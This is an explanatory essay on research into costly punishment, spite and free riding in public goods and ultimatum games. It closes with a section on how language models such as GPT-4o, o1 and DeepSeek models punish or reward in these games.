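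"Shunners" contribute to the project and help anyone in good standing, but refuse to help anyone who did not contribute. Refusing costs them nothing and does not damage their reputation because others regard it as justified. Members who help everyone earn less than shunners because they also pay to help non-contributors. Accidents undermine costly fines but strengthen shunning, because shunners save money by not helping people who are temporarily in bad standing.

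Shunners keep free riders out as long as a member would lose more in future help than they would give up by contributing. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, the help is worth about 18 units and the contribution five. Neither amount depends on how much the project benefits the group, so shunning, like the rule of 1992, can also sustain harmful customs. The model doesn't explain how shunning begins. If a few shunners appear in a population whose members help one another but ignore contributions to the project, they refuse to help people whom everyone else considers respectable. The others then think the shunners are behaving badly and stop helping them.

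Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project and then help no one. When he added them to a simplified version, cooperation broke down. In the original model, though, a member who refuses to help someone in good standing loses their own good standing, so the others would refuse to help them. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how closely members track refusals to help.

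*Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) applies reputation to fines that do cost the punisher something. In its game, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, who can then pay to fine the donor. Each recipient fines only donors who refused, only donors who helped, everyone, or nobody. Some donors always help, some never do, and others are opportunists, who help if they know that the recipient fines those who refuse. A donor knows the recipient's habits with probability λ (lambda).

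Let the help be worth b to the recipient and a fine cost the recipient γ (gamma). Take an opportunist who refuses to help when the recipient's habits are unknown. A recipient who fines refusals receives b when the donor knows this, and otherwise receives nothing and pays γ. On average, the recipient gets λb − (1 − λ)γ. A recipient who never fines gets nothing from such a donor, so in a large population fining pays when

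λ > γ / (γ + b).

In the main example, help was worth four units and imposing a fine cost one, so donors needed to know a recipient's habits only about one time in five. Above this threshold, recipients quickly came to fine only donors who refused to help, and donors began to help. This happened even when no recipient fined that way at the start, and even when donors always retaliated. When donors never knew recipients' habits, they refused to help, and the practice of fining only those who refused died out. In a version with larger groups, the threshold rose with group size.

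Recipients who fined everyone disappeared whether or not reputation mattered. Hilbe and Traulsen call this strategy spite, and found that it becomes established only when interactions are anonymous, populations are small and fines are cheap to impose. Many laboratory experiments have all three features, so they may make people look more spiteful than they are.

The result suggests that punishment of free riders can persist without indiscriminate harm. It doesn't show that such punishment can persist without a wish to harm free riders, because the strategies in the model have no motives. Whether a recipient fines refusals out of vengeance or to protect a reputation, the strategy and earnings are the same, but Macé and colleagues would count the vengeful recipient as spiteful. Hilbe and Traulsen describe punishment as "ultimately a selfish decision", but in their simulations people merely copy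 successful behavior. Anger could produce that behavior in a person who never thinks about the benefits.

### When a calculating agent would punish

An agent without anger could also work out that fining D is profitable. It needs to see what D contributed, expect D to contribute more after a fine, and expect enough further rounds with D to recover the cost. If A spends five tokens on a fine that makes D contribute fully, A recovers them in one later round.

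People usually respond to a fine with less than full cooperation. In the fixed groups of 1996, low contributors who gave more after a fine raised their contributions by an average of 4.6 tokens. If D did the same, A would get back 1.84 tokens per round and would need three later rounds to come out ahead. If the game has no fixed end and has a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, A can expect three more rounds. Full cooperation from D would then be worth an average of 24 tokens to A, so A could expect to gain from the fine even if D had only a one-in-four chance of changing.

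Roberts argues in *When Punishment Pays* (2013) that under conditions typical of experiments where the same people play repeatedly, punishing is in the punisher's own interest and poses no second-order dilemma. This is correct if A's only choices are to pay or to let D keep free riding. But A would prefer B or C to pay, because A would then get the same eight tokens per round for nothing. Each of the three has a reason to wait for the others, so D may go unpunished for some time even though any one of them would profit from punishing.

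Conditional promises can remove the reason to wait for others to punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), modelled people who punish only when enough others are willing to join. If A, B and C each agree to spend two tokens only if the other two do, C can no longer keep the tokens and still benefit from the punishment. By backing out, C would save two tokens but lose eight in every later round.

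If each person punishes only occasionally, a group can share the cost of punishment without any agreement. Krasnow and colleagues, in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), let each person's probability of punishing evolve. In groups of 25 it settled at around 10 percent, which gives a free rider roughly a 90 percent chance of meeting at least one punisher, and about 95 percent of choices were cooperative. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, drew punishers at random from among the contributors. This could sustain full cooperation if enough people contributed at the start, but the model assumes that anyone drawn always pays, whereas a selfish contributor would try to avoid paying.

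Players who care only about money have no reason to punish in the last round. If they also know when the game will end, and know that the others care only about money, they have no reason to punish in earlier rounds either. In a ten-round game, nobody pays for a fine in round ten, so everyone free rides in that round. A fine in round nine cannot change that, so nobody pays for one then either, and the same logic applies back to round one. This reasoning no longer holds if players are unsure when the game will end or whether the others are really so selfish.

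Fehr and Gächter's players fined anonymous strangers even though they could not profit from it. They may have had an intrinsic motive to punish, or they may have applied habits from everyday life, where people meet again and talk about one another. In either case, they were not calculating how to earn the most in the experiment.

### Anger as a commitment

A player who cannot profit from punishing has trouble making a credible threat. In a single encounter, a calculating A might threaten to fine D, but D knows that A will not want to pay for the fine once the contributions are in. D free rides, and A earns 24 tokens. If D instead knows that A would be angry enough to spend five tokens on a fine, D does better to contribute. A then earns 32 tokens without having to fine anyone, so A profits from being willing to punish at a loss.

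The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out this idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and another economist, Robert Frank, developed it in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the theory from the study of credible threats in game theory, through evolutionary biology, to experiments.

One of these experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Reed, DeScioli and Steven Pinker had proposers read a responder's demand while watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. When the responder demanded half the money, the threat to refuse anything less was believable anyway, and the expression didn't affect offers. When the responder demanded 70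 percent, proposers offered more if the face was angry. That threat is harder to believe because a responder who refuses a slightly smaller offer gives up a lot of money.

The benefit depends on D knowing about A's anger before deciding what to contribute. If angry people look like everyone else, D can only guess how common they are. If some groups would fine D 18 tokens and the rest nothing, D should contribute when more than two thirds of groups would impose the fine, because the expected fine then exceeds the 12 tokens D gains by free riding. A's own anger hardly changes that proportion. It makes every free rider in the population slightly more cautious, but A alone pays to punish D if D free rides anyway. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, so hidden anger needs some other explanation, such as competition between groups.

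Visible anger has the opposite weakness, because people may fake it. Proposers responded to the face alone in the clips, so a calm person with a convincing scowl could have gotten the same offers. If many people did this, a scowl would no longer be evidence of anger. Frank argues that some expressions of emotion are hard to produce at will, so they remain informative, though imperfectly.

Words and past conduct may also make a threat believable. *Credible Threats* (2025) develops a theory in which a communicated threat works through the beliefs and emotions of the people involved, and can have a large effect where standard analysis predicts none. Hilbe and Traulsen suggest that anger protects a reputation by making people ignore the immediate cost of fining someone. A person who weighs that cost each time will sometimes wrongly assume that nobody is watching, let a free rider go, and become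 known as someone who can be cheated. Acting from anger means paying for some fines that nobody sees, but it avoids that reputation.

### Where calculation is not enough

| Situation | Would a purely calculating agent punish? | What would an intrinsic motive add? |
|---|---|---|
| Same partners, visible contributions, more rounds likely | Yes, if it expects a response and cannot leave the cost to others | Someone who acts without waiting for the others |
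| New partners who know how one has punished before | Yes, if enough of them know | Consistency when the agent is unsure who is watching |
| Free riders who will need help later | Yes, since refusing saves the cost of helping | Little |
| A last round that everyone knows is the last | No | Deterrence, if free riders know of the motive beforehand |
| Strangers who will never learn who punished | No | Benefits that go to other people |

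The second premise is therefore true of the last two situations and mostly false of the others. An agent that reasons well and expects to deal with the same partners again could punish free riders without wishing to harm anyone. Its punishments would weaken as the end of the relationship approached, and free riders who understood this would wait until then to free ride.

Even where these models require an intrinsic motive, it need not be spite. A would pay five tokens in the last round if A wanted to see D suffer, but also if A disliked unequal earnings or had a settled policy of fining free riders regardless of the consequences. Any of these motives would deter D equally well if D knew about it. Experiments on motives are needed to find out whether people who punish free riders want to see them suffer.

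## Do spite and the punishment of free riders come from the same motive in people?

The worry about anti-spite training assumes that, in people, the wish to harm others and the readiness to punish free riders come from the same motive. Economists test this by predicting what each possible motive would lead a player to do when another player free rides, then designing games in which those predictions differ.

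### Weights on other people's earnings

In the simplest model, A cares about A's own earnings and also puts a weight on what D earns:

U = π_A + w × π_D

π_A and π_D are the two players' earnings, and w is the weight A puts on D's earnings. With more players, A has a weight for each of the others. If A is purely selfish, the weight is zero. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, call A spiteful if the weight is negative whatever the other person did and whoever was earning more. If A enforces a norm, the weight is zero or more for people who contribute and negative only for people who break the norm.

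If each token A spends on a fine takes r tokens from D, A loses one token and gains the equivalent of r times the size of its negative weight on D's payoff. A therefore pays when that weight is stronger than −1/r. At a punishment ratio of 3 to 1, any weight stronger than −⅓ is enough. At 1 to 1, the weight must be stronger than −1, which means A cares more about D losing a token than about keeping its own. An agent with a weight of −½ would fine D at 3 to 1 but not at 1 to 1.

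Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different model in 1999, in which people dislike inequality. For two players it is

U = π_A − α × (how far A is behind D) − β × (how far A is ahead of D),

and with more players A averages over the others. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. At 3 to 1, each token A spends closes the gap with D by two tokens. In the four-player game it also puts A one token behind B and one behind C, which cancels the benefit, so A will fine D only if B and C pay too. At 1 to 1, A and D lose the same amount and the gap stays as it was. Someone who only dislikes inequality therefore never fines at that ratio.

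David Levine's 1998 model keeps the weights but lets them depend on how kind or spiteful A is by nature and how kind or spiteful A believes D to be. Free riding is evidence that D is less kind, so A puts a lower weight on D after D free rides. Even a kind A can put a negative weight on someone who seems spiteful. The weights always lie between −1 and 1, so this model too predicts no fines when a fine costs A as much as it costs D.

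| A, a contributor, is moved by | Fines another contributor at 3 to 1 | Fines a free rider at 3 to 1 | Fines a free rider at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (weight 0) | No | No | No |
| Mild spite (−0.5 for everyone) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong spite (−1.5 for everyone) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild norm enforcement (−0.5 for free riders) | No | Yes | No |
| Strong norm enforcement (−1.5 for free riders) | No | Yes | Yes |
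| Dislike of inequality | No | Sometimes | No |

Another group of theories, starting with Matthew Rabin's in 1993, assumes that people want to harm those who have been unkind to them. These theories allow for fines at any ratio of the punisher's cost to the punished person's loss.

### Changing the price of a fine

Falk and colleagues used these differences to separate the motives. Students in Zurich played one anonymous round in groups of three, and each player either cooperated or defected. If all three cooperated, each earned 36 tokens, and if all defected, each earned 20. A lone defector earned 44 and the two cooperators earned 24 each, the same amounts that D and the contributors earned in the four-player game. Players could then pay to take up to 25 tokens from each of the others. Before learning what the others had done, they stated how much they would take for each combination of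 choices the others could have made.

For 120 of the players, each token spent on a fine took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator, so fining improved the punisher's position relative to the target. For another 93, each token spent took one token from anyone, so fining could not improve their relative position.

| Share who fined | At 2.5 or 3⅓ to 1 | At 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators fining defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
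| Cooperators fining cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors fining defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors fining cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

At the higher ratios, defectors fined cooperators and other defectors about equally often, which fits spite but is hard to explain as fairness. At 1 to 1, only one defector out of 46 still fined anyone. Cooperators fined almost only defectors, and most of them kept doing so at 1 to 1, when a fine could no longer narrow the gap. Those who fined took an average of 8.3 tokens from a defector at the higher ratio and 8.0 at 1 to 1, so they spent about two and a half times as much at 1 to 1 to do nearly the same damage. Falk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for fining defectors is retaliation, a desire to harm people who acted unfairly.

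In some theories of fairness, people compare their own earnings only with the group's total or average, so they would fine whoever is cheapest to fine. To test this, one condition of the experiment made cooperators cheaper to fine than defectors, yet 45 of the 73 cooperators in that condition fined only defectors.

The cooperators' choices also don't fit a constant weight on the defector's earnings. With a constant weight, a player who finds it worth paying to take one token from a defector should keep going to the limit of 25, but most who fined took fewer than ten. They behaved as if they had decided how much a defector should lose and then paid for it, which is closer to a sense of proportion than to an open-ended wish for the defector to suffer.

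The disappearance of the defectors' fines is weaker evidence about their motive. Falk and colleagues infer that these players wanted to increase their lead over others. But a defector who put a weight of −0.5 on everyone's earnings, and had no interest in leads, would also fine at the higher ratios and stop at 1 to 1, because the fine had become too expensive. Stopping at 1 to 1 shows that the defectors' wish to do harm was weaker than the cooperators', but only the choice of targets shows that the two groups wanted different things.

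Macé and colleagues count retributive motives as spite, so they would still call a cooperator spiteful for paying one token for each token a defector loses. By their definition, the Zurich students showed spite towards everyone and spite towards wrongdoers, and the second kind was more common and more determined.

### Punishers who would not contribute

Falk and colleagues sorted people by what they did when others could fine them, which makes some selfish people look cooperative. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, measured people's willingness to contribute before the game. They asked 184 students in Nottingham how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half would give more when others gave more, and a little over a quarter would give nothing whatever the others did.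 The students then played one round of the four-player game in new groups.

Without a punishment stage, the dispositional free riders contributed 1.9 tokens on average and the conditional cooperators 7.4. When players could fine one another at 2 to 1, the free riders contributed almost as much as the cooperators. Among players who met someone who had given less than they had, 57 percent of the free riders and 44 percent of the cooperators paid to fine that person, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both types reported more anger the further someone's contribution fell below their own.

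In a second study with 272 students, Weber and colleagues drew each player's punishment ratio at random after everyone had contributed, so the ratio could not affect contributions.

| | Conditional cooperators | Dispositional free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Average spent on fining lower contributors, at 3 to 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Average spent on fining lower contributors, at 1 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Share who fined them, at 3 to 1 | 60% | 71% |
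| Share who fined them, at 1 to 1 | 29% | 39% |

Unlike the Zurich defectors, the Nottingham free riders kept fining others at 1 to 1, perhaps because the two groups were different kinds of people. Most of the Zurich defectors had kept their tokens despite the threat of fines, and were fining people who had treated them no worse than the defectors had treated others. Most of the Nottingham free riders had contributed out of fear of a fine, and then resented those who hadn't. Weber and colleagues suggest that some people are willing to exploit others, but that nobody likes being exploited.

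Both types spent about half as much at 1 to 1 as at 3 to 1, whereas the Zurich cooperators spent more. The Nottingham players could assign at most five points to each target, so at 1 to 1 nobody could take more than five tokens from a free rider. Some may have thought such a small fine pointless. Others may have fined at 3 to 1 only to narrow the gap in earnings. The samples were small, with 35 dispositional free riders at one ratio and 41 at the other, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the types.

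In *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021) removed the fear of fines for a minority of players by making them immune to punishment. On average, these players learned to stop cooperating, even though the people around them cooperated a great deal. Many still kept fining others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that cooperation and punishment do not form a single altruistic trait.

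Comparisons across games suggest that cooperative or altruistic people are not especially likely to punish. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, even months later, but were not more likely to punish norm violators. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found the same overall lack of correlation across several countries and suggests that anger may explain punishment better than altruism. Toshio Yamagishi and others found in 2012 that people who refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game are no more cooperative in trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (2016), Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues found that a sample of extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than ordinary people.

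So people's readiness to punish free riders does not come from general goodwill. That removes one reason to think a kinder agent would punish more, but the readiness could still come from general ill will.

### Fair punishers and spiteful ones

*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) tested this by looking at how punishers behave when nobody can punish them. In the ultimatum game, a player who refuses an offer loses that money but also leaves the proposer with nothing. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. 754 adults from one city and 623 university students played both games with 20 euros.

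In both samples, people who gave away half as dictators and people who gave nothing refused unequal offers most often. Among those who refused, 70 percent of the adults and 72 percent of the students gave half, while 17 and 15 percent gave nothing. Brañas-Garza and colleagues treat those who refused and gave nothing as clear cases of competitive spite, because a selfish person would accept any positive offer and a fair person would share.

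Weber and colleagues' results can also be read another way. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person with a high α and a β of zero hates having less than others and doesn't mind having more. Such a person keeps all 20 euros as a dictator and refuses a poor offer as a responder. This is hypocritical, but the person has no wish to harm anyone who is not ahead of them. We cannot use the two games to distinguish this person from one who wants others to have less in every situation.

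Yamagishi and colleagues compared people who punished unfairness to themselves and to others with people who punished only unfairness to themselves. Their 453 participants from the Tokyo suburbs played the ultimatum game and also watched a dictator treat a third person unfairly, with the option of paying to reduce the dictator's earnings. The 144 people who punished in both games were well above average in generosity and cooperation across seven other games. The 119 who refused unfair offers to themselves but did not punish the dictator were about as far below average. In a questionnaire, this second group also expressed a stronger liking for the outcome in which they exploited a cooperative partner.

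People who punish only on their own behalf are evidently less public-spirited, but this doesn't show that they are spiteful, because someone who defends only their own interests would behave the same way.

Personality measures give more direct evidence of a taste for cruelty. In 2017, Stefan Pfattheicher, Johannes Keller and Goran Knezevic linked everyday sadism, the enjoyment of cruelty in ordinary life, to antisocial punishment in public goods games, particularly among people who relied on intuition. *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* reports that people with higher psychopathy scores punished more when they were the victims but not when they were bystanders, though the regression result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. These findings connect cruelty with fining contributors and with personal grievances, but not with fining free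 riders on behalf of a group.

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to sort people by their motives for punishing. They recruited representative samples of 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States for six games in which another player could steal 20 pence. Participants could then pay 10 pence to take money from that player, whether or not the player had stolen. The games varied who ended up ahead, whether a computer had made the other player's decision, whether the victim was someone else, and whether paying 10 pence took away 30 pence or 10 pence. Each motive predicted a different pattern across the twelve decisions, two per game.

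| Pattern that a person followed exactly | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Never punish | 873 |
| Punish when theft leaves earnings less equal | 136 |
| Punish when theft leaves oneself behind | 129 |
| Enforce a norm against theft, including for others | 24 |
| Deter a thief from stealing from oneself again | 15 |
| Take revenge for any loss, at any ratio | 11 |
| Get ahead, or widen a lead | 6 |
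| Punish only people who did not steal | 0 |
| No single pattern | 816 |

More than four in five of the people who followed one punishing pattern exactly responded to inequality. This seems to contradict Falk and colleagues, who found that a dislike of inequality could not explain most fines on defectors at 1 to 1. But in the 1 to 1 game of Claessens and colleagues, the theft left thief and victim with 50 pence each, while in Falk and colleagues' game, defecting left the defector 20 tokens ahead. Earning less than someone else may provoke people to punish even when punishment cannot close the gap. If so, unequal earnings are part of what makes an act seem wrong.

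Fines on people who had not stolen did not fall at 1 to 1, which also differs from the Zurich result. Some of these fines may have been whims, since only ten pence was at stake. Participants who said they had meant to punish people who did no harm also tended to say they had decided at random.

Other fines that look spiteful may have different motives. In *Punishment Without Crime*, Belianin (2013) let some players in Russia buy insurance against fines after they had chosen whom to fine, and they could pay for it with the money they had set aside for fining. Players who fined only because they feared being fined could now protect themselves instead. Belianin concluded that fear was the main motive for fining higher contributors, and that the wish to outdo others accounted for about a third of such fines.

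*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) proposes conformity as another motive. It reanalyzed the experiment in sixteen cities and found that 55 percent of players in Athens, against 10 percent in Boston, were "norm-keepers", who fined both people who gave less than they did and people who gave more. In a new experiment in Haifa, fines grew with the difference between the punisher's contribution and the other player's, in either direction. High contributors received about as many fines when players never met twice as when they could meet again, which is evidence against revenge as the motive. Falk and colleagues would classify defectors who fine everyone as spiteful, but if the fines depend on the difference from the punisher's own contribution, the punisher may just dislike people who behave differently.

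### Punishment that its target never learns of

A 2004 brain-scanning study by Dominique de Quervain and others suggested that people enjoy punishing. The researchers scanned people as they decided whether to punish a partner who had abused their trust. The dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active in those who paid more to punish. But Yamagishi and colleagues later found that part of this region, the left caudate nucleus, was larger in people they called spiteful punishers than in people who punished in both games. They suggest that only the spiteful punishers look forward to the target's suffering.

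Neither result shows what punishers enjoy. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) point out in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* that the striatum also responds to rewards far in the future. The activity could therefore reflect the expected benefits of better behavior. The striatum sometimes responds to unpleasant outcomes as well. The difference in caudate size was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold, and Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a larger caudate is more active during punishment.

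Crockett and colleagues looked for retributive motives in behavior instead. In their experiment, 111 men each played 54 games, with different partners each time. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee then returned none, a quarter or half of it to one of them, while a computer decided how much to return to the other. The punisher could spend up to five more francs to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice the amount spent.

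In half of the games, the trustee received a message about any punishment, and in the other half the trustee never found out. Trustees could not work out from their final earnings whether anyone had fined them, because the experimenters did not tell them how much money they had received or how much the computer had given away. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

Hidden fines cannot teach the trustee anything, but the punishers still imposed them more often, and made them larger, for trustees who returned nothing than for those who returned a fair share. They did so when they had been cheated themselves and, less strongly, when the bystander had been cheated. They fined more when the trustee would find out, so they also wanted to teach a lesson.

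In some games, a computer decided how much the trustee returned, so the earnings were the same but the trustee was blameless. People who only dislike inequality or wish everyone ill should fine blameless trustees just as much. The punishers fined them less, so a motive aimed at the wrongdoer must account for part of the hidden punishment. Afterwards, the punishers rated their retributive reasons at an average of 1.75 out of 5 and their wish to deter at 3.06. Those who said they wanted to deter did spend more on punishment when the trustee would know about it, but retributive behavior did not correlate with what people said about retribution.

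This is the clearest evidence that some people will pay to harm a wrongdoer when the harm achieves nothing else. Crockett and colleagues note that such a preference can lead to punishment without any social benefit. But the punishers may have been applying a habit from everyday life, where people who are punished generally notice. Retribution may also involve more than a wish to harm. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes earlier findings that people's satisfaction after punishing depends on how the punishment affects the transgressor. If punishers are more satisfied when the offender understands, part of what they want is for the offender to recognize the wrong.

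### Fairness that depends on spite

In the experiments so far, spite either hurts contributors or has no use. Patrick Forber and Rory Smead described a way it could benefit a group in a 2014 model of the ultimatum game. Their players make either fair or unfair offers, and either accept or refuse unfair ones. For example, with ten tokens to split, a fair offer might be five and an unfair one two. Each pair plays twice, so that each player makes one offer.

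| Type | Offers | Accepts an offer of two? | Earns against a spiteful player | Earns against an easy rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2 | Yes | 2 | 13 |
| Spiteful | 2 | No | 0 | 13 |
| Fair | 5 | No | 5 | 10 |
| Easy rider | 5 | Yes | 7 | 10 |

Rational players do well until they meet spiteful players, who refuse their unfair offers. Easy riders do better against spiteful players than any other type, because they make fair offers and accept whatever they get. Since they never refuse an offer, they are second-order free riders. They earn as much as fair players where everyone is fair, and more where someone is spiteful. In this example, easy riders earn more than rational players only if more than three in eight of the players they meet are spiteful.

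If players met at random, spite could not remain that common, because spiteful players earn nothing from one another. In a population shared with easy riders, they would settle at about three in ten. Forber and Smead therefore let players meet other types more often than they would by chance. Spiteful players then meet one another less often, and both spite and fair offers can spread. In Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds*, Forber suggests that fairness may have arisen as a way to handle antisocial people rather than to solve problems of cooperation.

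The model's spiteful players behave like the people in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' samples who gave nothing and refused unequal offers. If such people keep others fair, removing them would let rational players take over from the easy riders. But the spiteful players that keep the model's population fair also harm it, because they exploit every fair offer and destroy money whenever two of them meet. The model also does not represent motives, so a player who refuses unfair offers out of pride would have the same effect.

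### What the tests can show about an agent

A general wish to harm and a readiness to punish free riders are different dispositions in people, though some people have both. They differ in whom they target, both in Zurich and in the comparison between deliberate and computer-made decisions. But much of the punishment that cannot benefit the punisher includes a wish to harm the wrongdoer, and the proposal to train against spite covers that wish too.

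Experimenters can use the same tests on any agent that makes choices in games, because the tests don't rely on what the agent reports about itself.

| The agent still punishes when | So the reason cannot be only | It could still be |
|---|---|---|
| It will never meet the target again | Gain from the target's later contributions | Retribution, spite, dislike of inequality, habit |
| The ratio is 1 to 1 | Closing a gap or widening a lead | Retribution, strong spite, habit |
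| The target will never find out | Teaching the target a lesson | Retribution, spite, dislike of inequality, habit |
| A computer made the target's choice | Retribution | Spite, dislike of inequality |
| The target contributed more than the agent did | Enforcing a norm of contributing | Spite, revenge, fear, conformity |
| The victim was someone else | Personal revenge | Retribution for others, dislike of inequality |

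Continued punishment is more informative about motive than punishment that stops. An agent that stops punishing at 1 to 1, where a fine costs it as much as it takes from the target, may have wanted only to close the gap in payoffs, or may have found the price too high. Experimenters can tell these apart by varying the price gradually and the stakes separately. An agent that just finds fines expensive should respond smoothly to both.

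No single test identifies a motive, but a combination can narrow the possibilities. Suppose an agent fines free riders in secret, even though each fine costs the agent as much as it takes from the free rider, and leaves contributors and blameless targets alone. That agent is either retributive or following a fixed rule about free riders, and both kinds of agent would behave the same way in every game in the table. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to let the rule be satisfied another way, such as by having the free rider repay the group first, and see whether the agent still pays for the fine.

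## Do language models punish free riders?

Researchers can run the same games with language models by describing the rules in text and asking for a decision. The models often pay to punish when their only alternative is to do nothing, but they punish much less when they can reward others instead. When they play in groups, their fines often fail to raise contributions. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

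### Paying to punish a thief

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared pairs of models from four companies. Each pair had one model that answers directly and one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, and the other models came out within a few months of o1. Each model made each decision 100 times.

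In one game, the model and two other participants, B and C, start with 100 points each. B takes from C, gaining 30 points while C loses 50. The model can then give up six points to take 30 from B, or do nothing. In another game, the model has given 50 points to a partner, who received 100 and gave nothing back. Again the model can give up six points to take 30 from the partner. The table also shows how often each model contributed in a one-round public goods game.

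| Choices out of 100 | Contributed to the pot | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished a thief who robbed someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o nearly always punished wrongs done to others but seldom punished wrongs done to itself. Many people do the opposite, like the participants in Yamagishi and colleagues' study who punished only unfairness to themselves.

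But the two games differ in more than who the victim is. B took something, while the partner only failed to give. A fine of 30 also cancels B's gain exactly but leaves the partner 70 points better off than at the start. A model that applies a rule against theft, or that tends to restore the starting position, would punish B and spare the partner no matter who the victim was.

Reasoning lowered contributions in all four families, though those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99 to 93. Every reasoning model was less likely than its counterpart to punish the partner. The Gemini reasoning model and o1 also punished the thief less, but the DeepSeek and Anthropic reasoning models punished the thief more.

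The DeepSeek models seldom or never contributed, yet they punished in most trials. They resemble the dispositional free riders in Nottingham. In both models and people, willingness to contribute poorly predicts willingness to punish.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, with every mix of GPT-4o and o1 and 100 runs of each mix. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to count only what the pot added, which is at most 4,000 points per group. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and cooperation in groups with two of each fell from 58 percent to below 50. Players couldn't fine each other in this game, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have used fines to limit o1's free riding. GPT-4o punished a partner who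 gave nothing in 13 of 100 trials, which suggests that it might not have.

Other experiments have also found models willing to punish on behalf of strangers. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated a study in which people could punish someone for mistreating a third party. Simulated agents without assigned personalities punished every time, whereas people varied. Punishment fell by 16 percent when nobody would learn of the decision, which the paper attributes to concern for reputation. *Outraged AI* (2025) had people and models play the same 60 rounds of a similar game and report their emotions. It concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. But a model that reports anger may only be writing what a person in its position would probably write.

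The same problem affects the choices themselves, because models learn from text that includes many published accounts of these games and their results. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, warn that a model facing a standard game with a stated payoff table may retrieve a known answer instead of working one out. A model that fines thieves in a textbook game might not fine an agent that overuses a shared computing budget.

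### When models can also reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model each choose between two groups in every one of 15 rounds. Each group had a common pot that multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them among its members. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took three as punishment. The design follows a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which people used 1.66 punishments for every reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the models between January and March 2025.

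| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7% |
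| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |

Every model rewarded more than it punished. The four models without special reasoning training cooperated well and, except for GPT-4o-mini, hardly punished. GPT-4o-mini used two rewards for each punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether such models understand deterrence, and suggest that cooperation built on rewards may be less stable in the long run.

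The first four models had almost no free riders to punish, so these ratios don't show that the models would leave one unpunished. Preferring rewards makes sense in such groups because a reward moves a token from one member to another without reducing the group's total, while each token spent on punishment destroys four.

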